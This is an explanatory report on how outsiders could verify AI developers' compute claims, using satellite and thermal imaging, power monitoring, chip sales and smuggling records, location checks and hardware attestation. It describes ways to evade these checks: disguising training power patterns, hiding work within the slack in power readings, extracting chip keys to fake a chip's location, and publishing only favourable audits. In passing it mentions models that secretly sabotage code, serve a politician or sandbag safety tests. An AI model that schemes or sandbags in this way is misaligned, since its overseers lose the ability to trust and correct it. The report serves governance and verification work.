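| Power | H100-equivalents | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Very large buildings |
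| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 kW | 100 | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of tall towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious. A 100 kW data center fits into a 12-metre shipping container and is too small to justify cooling towers.

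The performance of Joshua Clymer's classifier for automatically recognising data centers is consistent with this. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four is a small number, and the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's true limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold is based on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

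Searching a whole country also produces false alarms. If 3% of a million small buildings have cooling towers, analysts would have to examine 30,000 buildings more closely, though many will have only a small unit on the roof. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so the amount of computing that fits in an inconspicuous building keeps growing.

### Underground, disguised and underwater sites

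A state that wants to hide a data center can hide it much better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

A developer could hide a data center in an old mine, where it can pass off the digging as mining and generate its own power. Seismic sensors might detect vibrations from the cooling equipment, but only if they are placed nearby, and damping can hide the vibrations. An ordinary industrial building is simpler to use, since deliveries and staff coming and going attract no attention.

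Data centres give off heat when they are running, and satellites can detect it. SatVu launched a thermal imaging satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu's images can capture activity by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres. This could help show whether a finished building is operating, which ordinary photographs rarely do. But other industries also produce heat around the clock. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* includes a thermal image of a cryptocurrency mine in Texas, which also houses many computers that produce heat.

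Putting the chips on the seabed would eliminate the need for cooling towers. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150 to 200 MW and probably 75 to 100 sealed pods. Existing undersea cables could supply the power, and seawater could remove the heat. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and today's pods have to come out of the water for repairs.

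Once such a cluster was running, thermal satellites would probably miss it. The warming at the surface is roughly:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

A cluster 100 metres wide that releases 200 MW of heat would warm the water by about 0.3°C, assuming the water mixes to a depth of 10 metres and the current is 0.17 metres per second. The sea surface naturally varies by at least that much, and most open coastal waters move faster, which would make the rise smaller. In a calm lake the rise could be 0.7°C or more, which is easier to detect.

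Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the cluster's transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 km. Getting that close usually means entering the suspected state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies. The best chance of catching the project is during construction, because only about 60 ships lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose a mine or a disguised building than an underwater site.

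### What electricity records add

A site that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity. Most commercial buildings use much less at night, while a data center's demand is high and nearly constant. Koopmanschap and Barten note that many other customers also have steady demand, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores and large hospitals. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. A utility would notice a new 10 MW customer, but could not tell from the load's size that the customer was training AI. A 100 kW site would not stand out among millions of ordinary businesses.

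Outsiders also need the utility's records. Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among the methods that need no consent from the suspected country, but a utility in a country that shields its developers is unlikely to share its data. A developer can also avoid the grid. Cleanview reports that power for Colossus 2 comes from gas turbines at a separate site across the state line in Mississippi, so the Memphis utility's records would not include it. But turbines are visible from above, so satellite images may still reveal a developer that generates its own power.

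### Telling training from serving customers

A developer might say that a data center only answers customers' requests and trains no models. The two kinds of work can show different patterns of electricity use over a day. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady load that keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, whereas demand from customers rises and falls. The pattern is weak evidence, because a developer can do other work when customer demand is low, and one site can do both jobs at once.

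Training also produces a faster rhythm in a site's power use, which rises and falls about once a second as the chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulated five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Longer averages blend the peaks with the dips, so hourly utility records would not show the rhythm.

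An operator could disguise the rhythm by varying the amount of work between pauses. The most effective version hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the disguised runs. The disguise also made learning less efficient, and in a trial with a very small model, training needed 93% more computation to get the same result.

Batteries between the chips and the meter might work better, since they could smooth the power use without slowing the training. Some other work, such as answering requests in large batches, can have a similar rhythm and set off the detector. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real data center.

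Even if a meter shows that a site is training a model, it is a poor guide to how much computation the site has done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same researchers, explains why. The energy a calculation uses depends on things the operator controls, such as the precision of the numbers. Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, and each could plausibly use between 1 and 1.4 units of energy. An inspector has to accept any reading up to 140 units of energy. If the operator does the declared work with 100, it has 40 left, which is enough for 80 hidden units of work at half a unit of energy each, if the chips have time to do it.

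The researchers found that, in the worst case, a power reading on Nvidia A100 chips could miss hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. A schedule designed to cheat hid work equal to at least 41% of that capacity. The worst case fell to about 6% when the inspector could also take steps such as rerunning the declared work, but those steps require much more cooperation.

Measurements closer to the chips can reveal more. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded the current in the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 AI models. Kimpson and colleagues report that a probe of this type can distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a similar probe to compare what a chip is doing with what its operator has declared. Both methods require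 someone to fit a probe inside the server and keep the operator from touching it, which a developer that refuses inspections would not allow. A fast meter for the whole site is more realistic because a willing utility might be able to install one on its own side of the connection. The meter would miss any power the developer generates itself.

### Which claims this evidence can refute

Satellite images can refute claims about large facilities at a known place and time, such as "this site runs at a gigawatt" or "we have no second data center here". They can also strongly support a claim that a region has no openly built 100 MW site. They are very weak evidence against a 1 MW site, or a larger one in a mine, because a search would probably miss those.

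Claims about a single training run usually can't be checked this way. DeepSeek's claim about training V3, for example, implies only about 2,000 chips running for two months. At 1.4 kW each, those chips would need less than 3 MW, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably and easy to miss inside a larger data center. Finding that DeepSeek had a much bigger site would not refute the claim either, because the claim covered only the final run.

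Satellite images and power readings don't help check claims about a model's behaviour or aims. A model that secretly sabotages one company's code can have the same number of weights as one that never does, and need the same chips, electricity and cooling. Images may not even show that a different developer has taken over a data centre's computing. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic took over the computing at Colossus 1 around the start of June 2026. In an image from two weeks later, Epoch AI found no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building.

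## Counting and locating AI chips

Satellite images can miss a small data center, and they rarely show which company is using a large one. Outsiders can also trace the chips through records kept by the factories that make them, designers such as Nvidia that sell them, and the server makers that install them. Customs offices may also record the shipments. The developer controls few of these records, so outsiders can often use them without its help.

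### How outsiders count chips

Only a handful of firms make AI chips and their key parts. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory into one unit. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. A developer that wants such chips must therefore get them from a known maker, directly or through middlemen.

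Epoch AI starts its count with the sellers' accounts:

chips sold = revenue from chips ÷ average price per chip

chips owned by one company = chips sold × that company's share of purchases

Epoch AI takes many of its prices and revenue shares from analysts and the press, and checks them against other evidence. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, which would be about 12.5% of the estimated 2.7 million sold. Epoch AI also checked Meta's share against its capital spending. If the share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's spending just as it was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate to about 13%.

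This method works well for large listed companies, which publish accounts, but poorly for a secretive private one. Epoch AI groups all Chinese buyers together, so its ownership data have no separate figure for DeepSeek or Moonshot. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chips may also start work weeks or months after their sale is recorded, because sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker.

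### Known owners, unknown addresses

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, have a known owner. But Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only 15% of them. It was looking only for large facilities, and its database now covers an estimated 46% of the world's capacity, so outsiders still lack an address for about half.

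Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers, and the other 3.4 million went to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A single cluster of a million H100s would need about 1.4 GW, so satellites would probably detect it unless it was underground. A hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each would be much harder to find.

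The records can also list the wrong owner for a chip, because the buyer may have passed it on. Epoch AI's figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which are presumably still counted under their legal buyers.

In October 2026 Epoch AI released a tool that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips go. By its estimate, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

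Any such count soon goes out of date. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth may have slowed since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At those rates, even a complete count would cover only 30–40% of the capacity that exists a year later.

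### From chips to the size of a training run

Outsiders who know how many chips a developer has can estimate how large a model it could train:

training FLOP = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and utilisation is 40%:

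100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

With 10,000 chips, the total would be 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

These figures are based on every chip working on one run for the whole period. Developers also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers, so the largest run is usually smaller than the formula gives. But the result is an upper bound only if every input has its highest possible value. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, about twice the speed assumed above. At that speed and with no time spent waiting, 100,000 chips could do 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, five times the first estimate. The developer might also train for longer or use chips that nobody has counted.

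Laws and proposed treaties also set thresholds in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the limits in several proposals, including one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the strictest limit. The table's last column shows how many H100s could reach each threshold in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

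| Threshold | Who uses it | Effect | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | *An International Agreement* | Approval and monitoring | 3 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | *An International Agreement* | Ban | 320 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra duties | 3,200 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Miotti; Aguirre | Licence | 3,200 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | California SB 53 | Safety and disclosure duties | 32,000 |
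| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Miotti; Aguirre | Ban | 320,000 |

Satellites can't enforce the lowest limits because a cluster of 320 H100s needs less than half a megawatt, far too little for them to detect reliably. *An International Agreement* would therefore also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

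### Why training size is a poor guide to danger

Better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to train a model with a given ability. If they halve it each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today would take about 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over three years, and a law with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer cover it. *An International Agreement* sets its ban at 10<sup>24</sup> partly for this reason. DeepSeek-R1, trained with roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, already exceed that limit.

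Developers can also improve a finished model with relatively little compute. The same proposal includes a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training of existing models. Letting a model process more tokens per task can also raise its performance, as UK AISI found in its cyber tests, and this adds nothing to the total training compute.

A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which developers to examine more closely, because few can afford a very large training run. But a small run does not show that a model is harmless, and the size of a run is no evidence of the model's goals.

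### Finding a chip by timing its reply

Sales records show who bought a chip, but not where it is now. GPS is little help, because its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The main alternative is to measure how quickly the chip responds to a message.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

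maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from the server to the chip and back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. Someone trying to cheat could use a faster link, such as a chain of microwave towers, whose signals approach the speed of light in air, about 300,000 km per second, so the safe limit is 1,500 km. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip within either distance can't be in mainland China.

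A chip's owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could be caused by distance, a long cable route or a busy network. A server in Hanoi, which is only about 150 km from China, would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out a chip across the border. Using several servers narrows down the location, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the result as a rough estimate, good enough to tell whether a chip is still in the country that imported it. The method doesn't reveal what the chip is calculating, which protects the owner's privacy but means that questions about training require other methods, such as having the chip report its own workload.

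The weakest point is the key stored on the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might extract it. A smuggler could then send the chip to China and leave the key on an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would respond on time. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

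### What location checks cost and miss

In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, compared the available ways of checking where a chip is. CSET judged that combining timed messages with physical inspections would work best, and found this more robust than video inspections, inventory software or asking owners to mail chips in. Timed messages also cost less than inspections and are easier to extend to more chips.

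CSET describes the overall cost as feasible but "non-trivial". The think tank IAPS was more optimistic. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's plan also relies on inspectors to follow up leads, and the inspectors would probably cost far more than the servers.

According to CSET, location checks would help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but they have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timed messages reveal little before chips reach the data center, when they are in transit or in a warehouse and smugglers can easily redirect them. US authorities have used a cruder method at that stage, secretly putting tracking devices in shipments they considered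 likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters.

Chips also go silent for innocent reasons. Suppose a company has 100,000 registered chips and 2% are switched off or under repair on a normal day. Investigators would see 2,000 silent chips, and 500 stolen ones might not stand out at first. To resolve such doubts, inspectors can visit and check serial numbers at random. By the rule of three, if they pick 60 chips and find all 60, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% are missing. At a site with 20,000 chips, about 1,000 could still be missing.

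CSET recommends letting companies choose how to verify locations at first, so that they can test different systems before the government mandates any of them. It also recommends that one body track where each chip should be, even after several resales, and that a certified third party run the servers. Chip makers would have a conflict of interest if they ran the servers themselves, since reporting smuggling could lose them a customer.

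### The evidence on smuggling

CSET calls it "indisputable" that AI chips are reaching unauthorised countries, including China, but says the exact number is unknown. Epoch AI has estimated the number mainly from indictments and journalism. These sources are more useful for proving that smuggling happens than for measuring it, because successful smugglers rarely appear in them. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, traced restricted Nvidia chips into China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. It also mapped the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips.

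Such evidence can build up slowly, as it did with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. US Commerce Department investigators began examining the company in 2024 because they suspected it was routing Nvidia chips to China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* found no public charges or court filings by December 1, 2026.

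On that day, Nvidia's Jensen Huang answered questions from members of Congress for 11 hours behind closed doors. In his prepared statement, Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Gioino reports that, according to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, Huang then accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up there. This does not show that Megaspeed sent them. The committee's Republican majority said that Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Nvidia must have sales records, but they show only the first buyer.

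### American law and Nvidia's own tools

As of December 4, 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on December 3.

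The committee's version of the act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from the act becoming law to require that exported AI chips have a security mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. Timed messages are one option, but the department could accept "periodic" inspections instead. Rehman objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move chips before inspectors arrive or, presumably, borrow some to fill the gaps. This is a good objection, because the calculation with 60 serial numbers works only if the owner can't prepare for the visit.

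The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. According to Transformer, Nvidia has said publicly that its chips can already collect the necessary data. It offers software called Fleet Intelligence that customers can install to monitor their own chips. A smuggler would not install it, so to be useful against an unwilling owner, location checks have to be a condition of sale or of the chip's continued operation.

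### Rented chips and old chips

A developer can train a model on rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Ownership records list the rented chips under Microsoft, Amazon or another provider. Epoch AI can estimate OpenAI's use because OpenAI disclosed that its computing used 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later. If a developer discloses nothing, outsiders need the cloud company's customer records, which they can get only if the company agrees or a government compels it to share them.

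Renting also gets around location checks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* describes a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. It would answer the landmark server the same way in either case. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Epoch AI notes that current export controls generally permit such remote use, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists. A Chinese developer could therefore train on banned chips while truthfully saying that it owns none.

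Software could add location checks to some chips sold before tracking begins, but only if the owner installs it. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that countries declare their existing chips when they join an agreement, followed by a search for any they left out. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing at recent rates, today's chips will make up only about 9–16% of the total in two years, but they will be as fast as they are now. A million untracked H100s could still do 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 90 days, three times the highest limit in the table, if someone could bring them together.

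### Testing a developer's compute claims

Chip data are most useful for exposing exaggeration. If a developer claims to have 500,000 new Nvidia chips, the claim has to be consistent with Nvidia's sales, the spending of Nvidia's customers and the cloud companies' capacity. Understatement is harder to catch, because the undeclared chips could be rented, smuggled or registered to another company.

Outsiders can test whether a claim about one training run is plausible. DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 H800 GPU-hours for V3, or about 10 billion chip-seconds. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100, so at 40% utilisation the run would have taken about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This matches the estimate in *An International Agreement* for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The match shows that DeepSeek's number is reasonable for a model of that size, but does not independently confirm it, because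 outside estimates rely partly on what DeepSeek published about the model.

A developer might also claim that it has never trained a model above a legal compute threshold, such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Chip data can come close to proving this for a small company. Even at full speed with 8-bit numbers, reaching that total in 90 days takes about 6,500 H100s. A developer that could use only 1,000 would need about 19 months of nonstop training. For a company with 100,000 chips, the same data show only that it could have crossed the threshold, so outsiders would also need evidence of what the chips were doing.

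A single banned chip with a traceable serial number would disprove a developer's claim that it used none, but someone has to see the chip. If Blackwell chips sold to a company in Malaysia stopped responding to a landmark server, investigators would have a reason to visit that company, but they would have no evidence that the chips had gone to DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia.

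## Remote attestation by chips

Remote attestation is meant to show what a chip is doing. The chip sends a signed statement about the software or workload it is running, which can be checked from afar. Location checks, by contrast, use the speed of a chip's reply to show where it is. If every AI chip supported attestation, outsiders could learn which models a data center runs.

### How a chip identifies its software

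Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes the basic procedure:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise its signatures. Nobody, including the chip's owner, should be able to read the key.
2. When software loads, the chip calculates a hash of it, which is a short fingerprint. One common method turns a file of any size into 48 bytes, so it would reduce Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights to 48 bytes too. Changing a single weight would give a completely different hash.
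3. The chip signs the hash with its key. It also signs a random number that the checker has just sent, so the operator can't pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The checker verifies the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with a known value.

Anyone can calculate the known value for open-source software or published weights. If the weights are secret, the developer has to supply the value, and the checker learns only that "something with this digest is running", as Imamura puts it.

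Some products already do part of this under the name confidential computing. The processor sets aside an encrypted area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. Cloud customers use it to keep their data secret from the cloud company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing and that UK AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. An earlier paper, *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), suggested hashing the code of military systems after an arms-control inspection, so that inspectors could detect later changes.

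### Is the served model the audited one?

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that links an audit to the answers users later receive. The developer loads its encrypted model into a protected area and the auditor loads its encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's secrets. The protected area runs the tests, signs a statement linking the model's hash to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log. When the developer later serves the model, another protected area checks that the model's hash matches and stops if it doesn't. Each answer comes with a signature linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

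Suppose a model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a March audit, so its failure rate on such requests is below about 1 in 1,000. In July, a customer gets an answer with a valid signature and the same hash as the audited model. If the hardware is secure, the weights have not changed, and the March result still applies to them. Statistical tests of a model's identity can miss a substitute that answers 10% of requests, but a customer who checks every signature would detect every substituted answer.

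The matching hash proves that the running model is the one audited in March, but it adds no evidence that the model is aligned. If the model secretly serves a politician, as the one built by Lamerton and Roger did, it had the same loyalty and the same hash in March. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even with secure hardware, because the science of testing models is still young.

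The same weights can behave differently with other instructions, tools or filters, so the signed report has to cover those as well. Any further training changes the hash of the weights, but the new hash doesn't show whether the developer made a minor correction or changed the model's goals. The model would therefore need a new audit after each update, even if the developer updates it every week.

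Compression causes a similar problem. The prototype can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. In the trials, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 51.4% on a knowledge benchmark, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary GPU. Other differences in the setup account for part of the gap.

Imamura points out that a developer could also run many audits and publish only the favourable ones. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing an audit by luck, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of earning at least one genuine certificate. Imamura recommends that customers specify which tests they require, but customers would also need to see the failed attempts.

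The technology is not yet ready to audit a frontier model. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small model on ordinary processors and produced fewer than two tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on a GPU. They expect GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. Imamura's prototype, from October 2026, audits short computer programs rather than language models. People with physical access to secure hardware have broken its protections before, so Imamura recommends that a neutral third party host the audits.

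### Whose consent hardware rules need

In Wasil and colleagues' scheme, hardware methods don't need the suspected state's consent. The argument is that the chip maker can build attestation into the chip and make reporting a condition of sale. A developer that wants the chips then has to accept the reporting, even if it would refuse an inspection.

Nvidia has begun to impose a condition of this kind. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, a previously optional tool. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips and supplies records for Commerce Department audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap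 and Barten counted.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the stated purpose of Nvidia's rule is to combat "possible smuggling and diversion", so the rule does not require anyone to report which models the chips run. The Chip Security Act, in the text that Rehman quotes, does not require this either. Newsroom America lists "company attestations" among the methods the act would accept, but these are presumably statements by companies, not signed reports from chips. Still, Nvidia's rule shows that a dominant seller can require reporting from customers who did not volunteer.

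Even with a condition of sale, the operator still controls the machine and can turn the reporting software off or disconnect the network. Baker and colleagues think chips could prevent this with secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software. If that software always recorded the chip's work, the owner could not simply skip or delete a record. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use.

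Older chips are another problem, because owners can't add missing security hardware to them and often can't repair design flaws. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped roughly that many data center GPUs in 2023 alone. A developer that wants to avoid reporting would have good reason to collect old chips.

A missing report is also hard to interpret, since chips stop reporting for innocent reasons too. As with a refused audit, a missing report proves more if the buyer had agreed to report, because failing to report then breaks the agreement whatever the chip was doing. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could presume that a missing report hides a more serious violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The presumption might be wrong, but the refusing party would still be accountable for the missing report.

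Finally, the checker has to trust the company that made the chip. If a Chinese developer uses Huawei chips, an American checker would have to rely on Huawei's certificate, and a Chinese checker would have the same problem with Nvidia's. Google designs its own AI chips, so anyone checking Google would be relying on Google's own certificate. Hardware rules therefore still require the developer's consent, which it gives when it buys the chips. This works only if the developer needs chips from a maker that is both trusted and willing to impose the rules.

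### Licences that run out

Offline licensing would give a developer a reason to keep reporting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that work only with a valid licence. In one version, each licence covers a set number of operations, and the chip counts down as it works. A developer that stops reporting doesn't get a new licence, and its chips eventually stop.

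The size of the licence limits what a developer can do after it breaks the rules. An H100 doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 40% utilisation would use up a licence for 10<sup>21</sup> operations in about 29 days. A developer with 10,000 such chips and fresh licences could still do 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before the chips stopped, enough to reach the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Smaller licences would reduce this total, but they would give the issuer more power, since it could shut down a rival's data centres sooner by withholding a renewal. Some proposals therefore require several parties to approve any such shutdown.

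*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with up to 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would add only about 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors of an H100. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

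Nobody has a working prototype of a secure counter. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. If they started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more ambitious device that would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which monitors all the data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could certify that a model took less than a given amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure. It could also enforce rules, for example by halting a large training run unless a safety test has been done. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and might permanently disable the chip.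 Owners might have to install an update every three months to keep the chip working.

The device doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested within two years and then added to existing chips. Ansari is more cautious, because no published work shows how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor.

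Even a perfect guarantee processor could not show how people intend to use a result. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, a model searching for software flaws does the same calculations whether its user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. They also think it would be very difficult to verify that nobody had trained a model to underperform on safety tests, at least without exposing the developer's secrets.

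### Proof of training

Many of these proposals build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which describes a way to check whether developers follow rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records to prove how it had trained the model in the snapshot. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could collect a large number of unmonitored ones.

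Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, and each of those 1,000 saves a snapshot during the run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000.

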